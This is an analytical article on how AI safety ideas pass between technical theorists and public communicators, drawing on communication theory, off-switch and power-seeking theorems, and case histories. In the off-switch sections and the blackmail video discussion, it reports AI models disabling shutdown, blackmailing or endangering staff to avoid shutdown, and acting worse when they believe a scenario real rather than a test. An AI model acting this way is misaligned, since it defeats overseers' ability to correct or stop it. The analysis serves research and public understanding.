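# Public communicators and technical theorists in AI safety advocacy

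## Two roles in AI safety advocacy

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some people prove theorems, test AI models and write papers for other specialists, while others produce the books, videos and interviews through which most people hear about the subject. Movements with a new idea or a warning about a new danger have often divided the work this way. The division can bring an argument to millions of people who would never read a paper. It can also change the argument and cause a movement to lose the trust of the people who know the subject best.

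### What the advocates fear and want

The central worry is that nobody yet knows how to guarantee alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that people know how to build ever more powerful machines but not how to make sure those machines steer the world somewhere good.

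Misalignment comes in degrees, and a slight case may not matter. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea. That system is misaligned by the usual definitions, but it is no cause for worry. Advocates fear a system so badly misaligned, and so capable, that it permanently takes control away from people. They call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Carlsmith, who wrote one of the standard reports on the subject, defined it more loosely in a 2022 talk at Harvard as the risk of an event that could destroy the entire future and everything the human species might do with it.

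AI safety advocates agree more about the danger than about how to address it. Some want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Others want transparency rules, outside tests of new models, or more computing power for alignment research inside AI companies. For most of the movement's history, advocates pursued these aims through jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, and they turned to the general public only recently. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the earlier approach an "inside game."

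The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger, though it cites no survey. But some of the field's most eminent figures, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, take the danger very seriously. The debate has more than two camps, and McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies.

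### The theorist and the communicator

A technical theorist mainly develops or tests a movement's claims for an audience of specialists. The term covers people who run experiments as well as those who prove things. A public communicator mainly explains or argues those claims to non-specialists, and in older cases is usually called a populariser. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment, calls himself both a communicator and a populariser in the Machine Ethics Podcast's *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles*.

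The labels describe what people do, not how much they know. Jeffrey Ladish worked as a security engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and then founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems can evade human control. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that after a couple of years he concluded that such research had become plentiful and that the field lacked people to explain it to non-specialists. He has since appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for a documentary.

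Others have reached the same conclusion and are funding communicators. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley took about a dozen established creators, including a TikTok book reviewer, and required 60% of their posts to be about AI's effects on society. In July 2026, nearly 60 more people moved to Berkeley for a month-long bootcamp, described in Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, that required one short video a day. Many of these communicators learned the vocabulary of AI safety only when they arrived.

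### One claim, from theorem to video

Advocates often claim that a sufficiently capable AI system may resist shutdown. This claim is based on instrumental convergence, a thesis that the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. According to the thesis, some intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with almost any final aim, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

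*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two co-authors, turns the claim about shutdown into a small mathematical game. A robot with a plan can disable its off switch and carry the plan out, or it can wait and let a human either allow the plan or press the switch. Suppose the robot takes its goal as given and calculates that the plan serves that goal. Waiting then gains it nothing, and the human might stop the plan by mistake. The robot therefore has an incentive to disable the switch, meaning only that this option scores higher. If the human is perfectly rational, however, there are no such mistakes and the robot loses nothing by waiting.

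The result changes if the robot is uncertain about what the human wants. If its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to her, acting at once is worth 0 on average. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because she lets the good plan run and stops the bad one. In general, if *U* is the plan's value to a rational human who knows that value, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than max(E[*U*], 0), the better of acting at once and shutting down. The paper therefore contains a remedy as well as a danger, but the remedy has limits. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot may still gain by disabling the switch, even with a perfectly rational human, when each of them sees only part of the situation.

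*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) takes a more general approach. It models the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and an agent's actions move it from one state to another. Shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave. If the agent can reach ten states in which it could stay for ever, including shutdown, and it maximises its average reward over unlimited time, it goes to whichever of the ten has the highest reward. Across all possible ways of rearranging the ten rewards among those states, shutdown has the highest reward in one-tenth of the arrangements, and in the rest the agent does better to stay on. This is the sense in which "most" goals favour avoiding shutdown.

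The theorem needs a finite model that the agent can fully observe, an agent that acts optimally, and a count that gives every shuffle equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complicated settings and that designers do not pick rewards at random, and they make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible. They also expect their main conclusions to generalise, and later theorems cover some suboptimal agents.

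Thorstad argues that discussions of this kind conflate three claims: that power would help an agent achieve many goals, that many agents will in fact pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far as to permanently disempower humanity. He observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he cares about other things too. In his view, neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish the last claim.

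Thorstad treats the instrumental convergence thesis as a step that needs proof. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *Instrumental Convergence* presents the same thesis as a basis for "relatively easy calls" about what superintelligent systems will do in practice.

Russell's own version for general readers is more interesting because he helped write the 2016 paper. His book *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019, two months before the first version of Turner's theorem, so the relevant conditions are those of the off-switch game. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on one of the book's chapters, Russell tells readers that switching the machine off will not work, since a superintelligent system "will already have thought of that possibility and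 taken steps to prevent it."

Russell keeps much of the technical argument. He correctly explains that the machine would disable its off switch because it would fail at its objective if someone turned it off, and that it needs no wish to stay alive. He also says, at the start and again at the end, that the problem lies with machines that pursue a fixed objective. But he leaves out the rational human and the exception that applies in her case, and he turns an incentive to disable the switch into a prediction that the machine will succeed in doing so. He doesn't present the remedy alongside the danger either, although he closes by calling for a different kind of machine and the book describes one. Specialists also adopted his shorter version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) includes it alongside Bostrom's thesis and Turner's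 theorem.

The last version is a YouTube video just over thirteen minutes long. Its makers published the lines they had sources for as *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*. The video is based on experiments Anthropic reported in 2025, in which researchers gave 16 AI models control of email in invented companies, along with access to sensitive information, and watched what the models did when a human planned to shut them down. Within sixteen seconds, viewers hear that a model blackmailed one employee and that a model "LITERALLY tried to MURDER" another.

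The video adds to the theorem with evidence from real models, which neither the 2016 paper nor the book had. The rest of the video is also more careful than its opening. It tells viewers that the scenario was a sting operation and that explicit instructions against such behaviour cut the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. It also reports that one model blackmailed far more often when it took the situation to be real (55%) than when it took it to be a test (6.5%).

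Most of the reasoning has gone. Among the 25 listed lines, the explanation comes from stories of AI systems that exploit badly chosen scores, such as a simulated creature that wins a race by being very tall and falling over. The makers also use a clip in which Hinton predicts that AI systems will acquire "a self-preservation instinct", the motive that Russell had told his readers to leave out. None of the 25 lines mentions that Anthropic had not seen this behaviour in actual use of its models, which Fortune (2026) did report.

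### Forms the division can take

Russell shows that one person can hold both roles. He runs a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and also instigated *Slaughterbots*, a widely viewed 2017 film against autonomous weapons. The astronomer Carl Sagan did something similar with nuclear winter in the 1980s. When someone in both roles leaves a condition out of a public account, they do so knowingly, having judged that the audience could do without it.

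The two roles more often belong to different people in the same movement, as with Charles Darwin and Thomas Huxley, who defended Darwin's theory in public. Robert Miles is a present-day example. When he appeared in Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), he was working with research institutes to explain their results. A communicator in this position has to learn the conditions under which a result holds before deciding which ones to mention, and the theorists may not see the script.

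An organisation can also move from one role to the other, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did when it turned from technical research to public argument. Its reputation from the old role then helps or hurts it in the new one.

### Reach, fidelity, understanding and credibility

People who argue over whether public communication "works" often have different results in mind. Four of them need separate names.

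Reach is how many people receive a message and how long they attend to it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. These figures don't measure how long people watched, since a view can last a few seconds.

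Fidelity is how much of the original claim the public version keeps, including its conditions and uncertainties. Anyone can check it by comparing the two texts, as in the off switch example above, without asking the audience anything.

Understanding is what an audience can correctly say about a claim and the reasons for it, which differs from agreement. A viewer can come away certain that AI will kill everyone without being able to say why, while a sceptic such as Thorstad can set out the argument premise by premise and still reject it.

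Credibility is how competent and honest an audience believes a speaker to be, and it may differ between the public, specialists and policymakers. A speaker's credentials can also affect it independently of content. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) compared Russell's *Human Compatible* with Bostrom's earlier *Superintelligence*. The reviewer found the contents hard to rank but thought Russell's was the better book "as an artifact", because Russell was a leading computer scientist and Bostrom was a philosopher.

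A message can gain reach while losing fidelity. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It went on to get 10 million views. The new title was probably less faithful to the experiment, because the detail was real but the title gave no hint that the victim was fictional. View counts don't show whether the additional viewers understood the experiment, or whether AI researchers who saw the title trusted Spartz less for it.

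### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on what the division of labour does.

- Theories of how claims travel from specialists to the public identify mechanisms to look for, but cannot tell how often those mechanisms operate or how strongly.
- Case histories follow real movements over decades, but nobody can rerun Darwinism without Huxley, and historians write mostly about movements that left a mark.
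- Experiments on audiences can isolate the effect of a single change in a message, but they usually measure reactions to one short text, minutes after people have read it.
- Comparisons of original claims with their public versions measure fidelity directly, and leave open what any reader took away.
- Measurements of AI safety outreach concern the right subject, but many come from groups with a stake in the result, and views are much easier to count than understanding.
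- Testimony from researchers and campaigners explains why they made their choices, though people who have chosen a role have reason to think well of it.

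## Theories of how claims change between specialists and the public

### The simplified copy and its critics

Most complaints about popular science assume that scientists establish a fact, popularisers write a simpler version for everyone else, and any difference between the two counts as damage. Terry Shinn and Richard Whitley, who edited the 1985 collection *Expository Science*, described this as the prevailing view inside and outside universities. On this view, popularisation plays no part in making knowledge. Myers, in *Discourse Studies of Scientific Popularization*, objected that it also treats the public as a blank slate.

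The best-known criticism came from a sociologist. Hilgartner (1990), in *The dominant view of popularization*, found no workable line between real science and popular science. A line based on setting would count scientists addressing scientists in scientific venues as doing science and everyone else as popularising, but it is often unclear which audiences count as scientific, because expertise comes in many grades and scientists speak in many roles. A line based on precision would be arbitrary, because precision is a matter of degree. Counting only the first report of a new fact as science also fails, because scientists have to repeat a result and argue about it before they agree that it is a fact, and a single paper may state the same finding in several ways.

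*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and colleagues, illustrates the last point. Its theorem holds only under restrictive conditions that the title omits, so by Hilgartner's reasoning the title already popularises the result.

Hilgartner then argued that it is mostly scientists who get to use the word "distortion", and that they use it when it suits them. Experts have wide discretion over what to simplify and how much, and they often simplify to persuade, for instance to win support for a research programme. Outsiders who simplify the same material remain open to the charge of distortion "even if they accurately repeat statements made to them by scientists". Sociologists call this boundary work, meaning what scientists do to mark some people or claims as outside science. When a machine-learning researcher complains that a viral video distorts the field, the complaint may be correct,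 but it may also be a way of keeping outsiders out of an argument in which the researcher has a stake.

The fidelity of a popular account can be partly checked against its source. Anyone can see that Russell's article for general readers leaves out the perfectly rational human of the off-switch paper. Whether that was a fair simplification depends on what readers needed the argument for, which cannot be determined from the texts alone. Hilgartner's criticism applies to the judgment of fairness but not to the comparison of the texts.

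People who see public claims as simplified copies of expert ones usually also assume that giving laypeople the facts they lack will make them behave more sensibly and trust science more. Researchers call this the deficit model. Wang, in *Dismantling the deficit model of science communication*, collects cases in which it failed. After the Chernobyl accident, British scientists tried to restrict sheep farming in the Cumbrian hills, but farmers noticed that the scientists ignored local variations in fallout and knew little about how hill farms worked. In other studies, telling people that alcohol causes cancer changed their beliefs but not how much they drank. A movement relies on the deficit model if it hires communicators because it expects the public to act once informed.

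### Fleck's two circles

More than fifty years before Hilgartner's article, the Polish-Jewish microbiologist Ludwik Fleck described knowledge as traveling in both directions between specialists and the public. His 1935 book, *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact*, starts from the "thought collective", his term for a group of people who exchange ideas and come to see the world in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck*, a mature collective splits into a small esoteric circle of specialists and a wide exoteric circle of people who use the ideas without shaping them. Priests and lay believers are divided this way, as are scientists and interested readers. Most people belong to many exoteric circles and few if any esoteric ones; an epidemiologist, for example, is a layperson about electric cars.

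Fleck thought that ideas change whenever they move, even between two experts, because each listener associates slightly different things with the words. In his view, they change more when they reach the public. A popular writer drops the technical details and the points that specialists dispute, explains the rest with vivid everyday metaphors, and writes as an authority. A journal article's "it seems that" becomes "it is a fact that" in the popular book. Wang quotes Fleck's description of the result as "simplified, lucid, and apodictic" (stated as beyond dispute).

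Claims can change this way without bad faith or a desire for clicks. It happens when scientists write their own popular books, and Russell's article, which turned an incentive into a prediction, is a fair example. Fleck was describing texts, and psychologists have since studied how such texts affect readers. One finding is the easiness effect, in which easy-to-read science makes lay readers more confident in their own judgement.

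The more original part of Fleck's theory is that popular knowledge also influences specialists. Future scientists first meet their subject in popular books, so they absorb a confident version of it before they see the doubts. Established specialists depend on public opinion for encouragement and money. Popular ideas can even direct what specialists look for. Fleck's main example was the blood test for syphilis that researchers developed in 1906. For centuries people had believed that the disease fouled the blood, and Fleck argued that this belief helped keep serologists looking for a change in syphilitic blood through a series of failed experiments. The moral horror of syphilis also helped. Tuberculosis was more common, but according to Fleck it attracted less effort because of its romantic reputation.

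This is only one case, and Fleck was using it to support a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the comparison with tuberculosis controversial, and notes that Eva Hedfors has questioned Fleck's competence as a historian of medicine. The same mechanism is still easy to recognise in AI safety, where specialists took up Russell's line about fetching coffee, though it did no harm there.

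Recruitment is the more serious matter. When theorists leave public communication to others, those communicators also introduce the next generation of theorists to the field. If young researchers enter the field because a book or video persuaded them that catastrophe is nearly certain, they bring that certainty with them, and some will later review papers and award grants.

### The certainty trough

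Fleck's account suggests that certainty grows steadily with distance from the research. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a more complicated pattern when he studied the guidance systems of ballistic missiles. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he calls it an oversimplification to expect that those closest to a technology will have the most confidence in it and that the ignorant will fear it.

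Donald MacKenzie's diagram plots uncertainty against distance from the place where people produce the knowledge. The engineers who built and tested missile guidance systems were closest. They were fairly uncertain because they had made the judgement calls themselves and knew where a different assumption would have changed the answer. The people furthest away, who distrusted the whole institution or backed a rival technology such as the manned bomber, were even more doubtful. Uncertainty was lowest in the trough between these groups, among people who were committed to the missile programme and believed the accuracy figures they relied on but had not produced.

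A movement's communicators belong at the bottom of the trough because they are committed to the cause and read the results without running the experiments. If MacKenzie's pattern carries over, they will sincerely be more certain that AI is dangerous than the researchers they cite. Some public figures fit this pattern. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) traced warnings by famous scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs between 2014 and 2018 about AI as an existential threat. Galanos writes that their expertise in other fields was undeniable but their knowledge of AI was questionable.

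Lahsen's *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) gives good reasons to be careful with the diagram. She studied climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, many of them at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. Some meteorologists who wanted to check the models against observations complained of a "fortress mentality", and one said the developers had "built themselves into a shell into which external ideas do not enter". Lahsen concluded that the people who produce a model are sometimes worse at spotting its faults than some of its users. She also found it hard to separate producers from users, since many groups contributed to each model.

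That difficulty is worse in AI safety, where a person can be close to the systems or to the arguments about them. A machine-learning engineer may never have thought much about instrumental convergence, and a philosopher who works on it may never have trained a model. Yudkowsky and Soares have worked on the arguments for longer than almost anyone. They are therefore among the people closest to the arguments, yet they are confident in their predictions, whereas MacKenzie's engineers, who were similarly close to their own subject, had doubts.

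Builders can be overconfident too. The essay *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* complained that researchers kept announcing that various professions were ending and that self-driving cars were about to arrive. AI's progress since then has made some of that confidence look less foolish. But the people nearest the technology were still the most confident, which is the opposite of what the trough implies.

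Communicators may be certain because they are at a middle distance from the research, or because people who were already certain choose to become communicators. Only the first explanation implies that a year in a laboratory would make a YouTuber more cautious. Distinguishing between them would require asking the same people the same questions before and after they changed roles.

### The fidelity model and the cost of silence

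Effective altruists turned the worry about lost nuance into a policy. Many of the people and much of the money in AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, proposed judging every way of spreading ideas by how much nuance it preserves. A channel does well if it can carry many ideas, lets people explore them in depth, allows the audience to respond, and reaches people in a setting where they might change their minds. A long conversation in person meets all four criteria, while a political argument on Twitter meets none of them.

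The example behind the model was "earning to give", the idea that some people can do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary than by working for a charity. The full argument depends on who would otherwise have taken the job and what the donor is comparatively good at, among other things. The philosopher William MacAskill took fifteen pages to set it out in a journal. Newspapers then covered the idea under headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Effective altruists soon heard their view repeated back to them as advice to make as much money as possible and give it away.

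Vaughan feared that crude publicity could do lasting harm. He borrowed another model, in which people vary in how aware they are of a set of ideas and how inclined they are towards them. Publicity that raises awareness but leaves people unenthusiastic may win some converts immediately yet reduce the number who ever join, because people who might have liked the full version have already rejected the crude one.

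The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* recommends moving away from the mass media and towards personal contact, local groups and nuanced research. The Centre also judged that inclination is harder to change than awareness, and chose to inform people who were already sympathetic. AI safety advocates have long taken a similar approach by preferring to work inside companies and governments.

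A campaigner who had advised politicians on social media later accepted the model but rejected the policy. The campaigner argued that if a movement stays off a platform, people there will still hear about it from critics, half-informed enthusiasts and people who borrow its arguments for their own purposes. They will end up with a picture of an "almost you" that the movement has no say in. On this view, an organisation should keep its own accounts and publish the best version of its message that a short format allows, backed by longer pieces for anyone who wants them.

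The disagreement is about what the audience would have heard otherwise. A short video that keeps three of an argument's ten conditions gives viewers a distorted idea if they would otherwise have heard nothing, but it is an improvement if they would otherwise have heard a version that kept only one. Arguments about AI have been hard to avoid since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the case against silence is stronger for AI safety now than it was for earning to give in 2017.

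But the reply also depends on the assumption that a movement's own communicators relay claims more faithfully than others do. Spartz wanted people to take AI danger seriously, yet he himself put "murder" in the title.

Vaughan's ranking of channels is also dated. In 2017 it was natural to equate a mass audience with a short newspaper article, but a three-hour podcast can now reach millions of people and go further into an argument than most conversations do, although listeners still can't reply. Nobody derived the model from data, and the Centre for Effective Altruism presents it as one of several simple models, each of which hides important issues. It lists reasonable things to worry about but doesn't measure how much any of them matters.

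### Paying people to take sides

The theories above treat one-sidedness as a defect, but in an economic model by Dewatripont and Tirole (*Advocates*, 1999), it is useful because it makes people look for evidence. In the model, a decision-maker must choose between cause A, cause B and the status quo. There may be a good case for A and, independently, a good case for B. She should adopt a cause if only its case holds up, and keep the status quo if both cases or neither do.

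The decision-maker cannot search for the evidence herself. Investigating one cause takes effort *K* and produces supporting evidence with probability *x*. The evidence is hard, meaning an investigator can hide it but not fake it. The decision-maker does not see how much effort investigators make, and she can base their pay only on her final decision.

Suppose a decision-maker hires one neutral investigator to look for evidence for two causes, A and B. If the investigator does nothing, the status quo stays. It also stays if the investigator finds evidence for both causes, because the two cancel out. Paying a bonus for the status quo would therefore reward idleness, so she can pay one only when she adopts A or B. One search leads to a bonus with probability *x*. Two searches lead to one with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), the chance that exactly one of them succeeds. The second search therefore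 adds only *x*(1 − 2*x*). If *x* is a half or more, it does not raise the probability of a bonus, so no bonus, however large, will get the investigator to look into both causes.

If each search costs £100 and succeeds 30% of the time, one search gives the neutral investigator a 30% chance of the bonus, and two give 42%. The extra 12 percentage points must be worth the £100 cost of the second search, so the bonus must be about £833. On average, the decision-maker pays £350 for £200 of work.

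If she instead hires two advocates and pays each only if she adopts that advocate's cause, each wins when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 21% of the time. A bonus of about £476 is then enough to make each advocate work, and the average bill falls to £200. Each works because the other side's success is a threat, whereas for the neutral investigator a second discovery would only cancel the first. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extended the analysis to contracts that also pay for the information itself and found that partisans still cost less than impartial agents.

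The model gives campaigners less support for arguing one side as hard as possible than they might think. It divides labour between advocates for opposed causes, each of whom both finds and presents the evidence, so nobody in it has the job of explaining another person's findings. It supports having well-motivated critics on each side of the question about AI danger, not splitting one side into theorists and communicators.

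The benefits of advocacy also depend on someone searching for evidence for the opposite case. If only A has an advocate, the decision-maker adopts A whenever evidence for it turns up. In the example, 30% of those decisions would have gone the other way if anyone had looked for evidence on B. AI safety advocates do have opponents, including Thorstad and other academics, who dispute their arguments, and AI companies, which have a financial interest in avoiding restrictions. The public debate as a whole therefore somewhat resembles a trial, but a single video does not. The model also needs a judge who hears both advocates. A legislative committee may come close to that, but someone who watches one YouTube channel hears only one side.

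Another requirement is hard evidence. Advocacy works best on the parts of an argument that a sceptical judge can check. The shutdown experiments meet this requirement reasonably well, since Anthropic described what it did and other researchers can try the same thing. Theorems meet it better. The claim that a future superintelligence would permanently disempower humanity does not meet it, because there is no hard evidence for it yet. This is the most alarming part of the argument about AI and also the hardest to check.

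### True reports that mislead

Audiences usually see only the evidence that someone has selected for them. In *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023) used computer simulations to study how this selection alone affects belief. They modelled journalists, but intended the approach to apply to popularisers, textbook writers and social media algorithms as well.

The simulation draws the sizes of events, such as the severity of hurricane seasons, from a bell curve with a variance of 1. Zero is the value that society regards as unremarkable, which may differ from the true average. A journalist sees the events and reports them by some rule. A reader then uses Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising probabilities in light of evidence, to estimate the true average and spread. Each simulated reader received 1,000 reports, and the simulation ran 1,000 times for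 every combination of settings. Readers got the right answer when journalists passed on a representative sample, so any error came from the reporting.

The study tested three practices. Hyperbole multiplies every event by some factor. Extremity bias reports only events far enough from zero, without altering them. Fair reporting gives equal space to events above and below zero, whatever their true proportions. Over many reports, the reader's estimate settles close to the average of what the journalist reports, which is easy to work out from the model's rules. The last rule in the table, under which a source reports only large events on one side, is an addition to these three.

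| Reporting rule | Reader's estimate if the true average is 0 | Reader's estimate if the true average is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every event, accurately | 0 | 1 |
| Every event, doubled | 0 | 2 |
| Only events more than 1.5 from zero, in either direction | 0 | 2.06 |
| Equal numbers above and below zero | 0 | 0.38 |
| Only events above 1.5 | 1.94 | 2.14 |

If the true average is 1, selecting extreme events to report misleads readers about the average as badly as doubling every number would, even though every report is true. Readers also become too sure, taking the variance to be about 0.57 when it is 1, because they rarely hear of mild cases. Journalists' ethical rules forbid exaggeration but include little about choosing the interesting story.

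Reporting that tries to be fair to both sides errs by understating claims. Decades of "balanced" coverage, for example, made climate science look less settled than it was. This understatement can help when journalists are also exaggerating, because it offsets some of the exaggeration.

Mohseni and colleagues then added confirmation bias to their model, so that readers tended to ignore reports far from what they already believed. At the strongest setting, readers take in a report one unit from their current estimate about 32% of the time, and a report two units away about 5%. Extremity bias now splits the audience, because no moderate reports draw readers to the middle and they drift towards whichever extreme is nearer. Two readers with identical starting beliefs can end up at opposite extremes depending on which reports arrive first. Fair reporting has a similar effect. The effect is worst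 when reporting is both extreme and fair, as in a television debate between someone who thinks AI will kill everyone and someone who thinks it is a fad.

In the simulations, slight exaggeration did not make sceptics take a danger seriously, though campaigners sometimes hope it will. Exaggeration makes the reports vary more, and biased readers pick the ones that suit them. According to the paper, exaggeration might still help where the public badly underestimates the danger.

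Exaggeration could bring a reader nearer the truth if he sees only a few reports. Suppose, as a simplification, that the true average is 1, and that a reader without confirmation bias starts at −1 and gives that belief the weight of five reports. Five accurate reports bring him to 0, and five doubled ones bring him to 0.5. After a hundred reports, the accurate ones bring him to about 0.90 and the doubled ones to about 1.86, which is further from the truth. Exaggeration therefore helps with an audience that listens only briefly, but not for a movement that hopes to keep people's attention for years.

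The zero point determines what counts as extreme and where the middle lies, so if the public starts out wrong about what is normal, coverage becomes more misleading, which can keep the public wrong. The paper holds the zero point fixed throughout and acknowledges that letting it move with public opinion might change the results considerably.

Mohseni and colleagues also left out sources that report only one side, which is the case that matters most for a campaign. The last row of the table suggests why. When the true average rises from 0 to 1, the reader's estimate rises only from 1.94 to 2.14, even though the reports are accurate. They expect that requiring fairness would improve beliefs a good deal in such cases, although it did harm in many of the cases they studied.

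All of this assumes that readers reason correctly from the reports but treat them as a fair sample of the world, never asking how the journalist chose them. Real audiences are sometimes more suspicious of that choice.

### What a listener should make of an alarm

A listener who does ask how the speaker chose needs to know two numbers: how often this speaker would sound the alarm if the danger were real, and how often if it were not. Suppose that he starts by giving some danger a 10% chance of being real. Speaker A sounds the alarm with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.3 if it is not. The chance that the danger is real and A sounds the alarm is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The chance that it is not real and A sounds the alarm anyway is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. Having heard the alarm, the listener should believe

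0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 25%.

If A stays silent, the corresponding figures are 0.01 and 0.63, and his estimate should fall to about 1.6%. A's silence is reassuring because A would probably have spoken up about a real danger.

Speaker B always sounds the alarm, whether or not the danger exists. His alarm is therefore no evidence either way, and the listener should keep his estimate of the probability of danger at 10%. If the listener mistakes B for A, he raises it to 25%, and B has misled him without saying anything false.

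Usually the listener doesn't know which kind of speaker he is hearing. Suppose he thinks A and B are equally likely. An alarm then raises his estimate of the danger from 10% to about 14%. It also lowers the chance that he is listening to A, the more credible speaker, from 50% to about 26%, because B sounds alarms much more readily. If the speaker goes on to raise the alarm about four unrelated dangers, each as unlikely as the first, and never reports that something turned out to be fine, the chance that he is A drops below 2%, and even a correct warning from him gives the listener almost no evidence of danger.

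Speakers are more informative when they are willing to pass on good news, and listeners can look for that willingness in both theorists and communicators. Theorists have more incentive to report good news, because a researcher can get credit for publishing a reassuring result, while a video about an experiment in which nothing went wrong is hard to title. But a theorist who entered the field out of alarm and treats every result as confirmation is no more informative than a communicator who reports only bad news. Some communicators do report good news. The blackmail video, for example, mentioned that explicit instructions made the behaviour much rarer, which a pure alarmist would have left out.

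Listeners can also consider B's evidence separately from B's alarm. An experiment that B describes and others can check may be informative even though B's decision to talk about it was not. Listeners still have to allow for the experiments that B chose to leave out.

Dividing the work between theorists and communicators can also mislead listeners, because many people may repeat one person's judgement. Suppose a theorist of type A, whose alarms are three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, raises an alarm and five communicators pass it on. A listener who has never heard of the theorist takes the five for independent speakers of type A. He triples his odds five times, moving from 1 to 9 (10%) to 27 to 1 (about 96%). He should triple them only once, to 1 to 3 (25%), because all five communicators are repeating the same alarm.

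## Case histories: Darwinism, free-market economics and the atomic scientists

### Darwin and Huxley

Thomas Henry Huxley, one of the best-known communicators in the history of biology, defended Charles Darwin in print and in speeches for decades. He also judged the theory for himself, and doubted that Darwin had proved its central part, natural selection.

*On the Origin of Species*, published in November 1859, made two main claims. The first was evolution, that species descend from earlier species. The second was that they change mainly by natural selection, in which individuals with useful inherited differences leave more offspring. Darwin was often ill and hated public argument, so he stayed at home in Kent, wrote letters, and left the speaking to his friends. After Huxley answered a hostile bishop at Oxford, Darwin wrote to him on 3 July 1860 that he "would as soon have died" as try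 it himself, and that critics would have "utterly smashed" him without Huxley and three others.

Huxley was an anatomist sixteen years younger than Darwin. According to *The Huxley-Wilberforce 'Debate' on Evolution, 30 June 1860* (Smith, 2013), he wrote three major favourable reviews of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* within seven months and lectured on it at the Royal Institution in London. In one review, *The Origin of Species* (1860), he took on what he called the "office of an interpreter" between the book and the public. Darwin had been short of room and had taken a good deal for granted. Specialists could supply the missing evidence from memory, Huxley wrote, but a novice was likely to think Darwin was just assuming things.

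Huxley was a specialist in his own right. Winsor (2021), in *I would sooner die than give up*, points out that he won a Royal Society gold medal a year before Darwin did, and that the nickname "Darwin's bulldog" dates from the twentieth century, though Huxley may have used it of himself once in private. In 1857 he and Darwin argued by letter about how to classify animals. Darwin thought a classification should be a family tree. Huxley replied that pedigree had no more to do with zoology than a person's ancestry has to do with the census.

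Huxley's doubt about natural selection concerned sterility. Breeders had produced pigeons that looked as different as separate species, but all the breeds could interbreed, whereas crosses between true species usually gave sterile offspring or none. To show that selection could make a new species, Huxley thought, somebody would have to breed two varieties from common stock that were infertile with each other. Darwin answered in a letter of 11 January 1860 that nobody knew what made species sterile with each other, so the pigeons' fertility proved little. He also cited varieties of mullein, a garden plant, that differed only in flower colour yet were less fertile when crossed. He conceded that "a mere advocate" could make much of the difficulty.

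A month later Huxley told the Royal Institution's audience that the theory "falls short of being a satisfactory theory", for the reason he had given Darwin. Darwin heard strangers call it a good lecture and agreed with them for 24 hours. But on 14 February he wrote to the botanist Joseph Hooker that, as an exposition, the lecture was "an entire failure". Darwin complained that Huxley had spent his time on horses and an old experiment with marble, had given "no just idea of natural selection", and had left out the facts about classification and embryos that Darwin thought his theory explained best. Hooker said more bluntly that Huxley had meant to back the book "but unfortunately managed to damage it", according to Epsilon, an online collection of scientists' letters.

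The communicator was less sure than the theorist, which is the reverse of what the certainty trough would predict. He was probably more cautious because he did research himself and had his own standard of proof. His lecture explained Darwin's argument poorly but did not overstate it.

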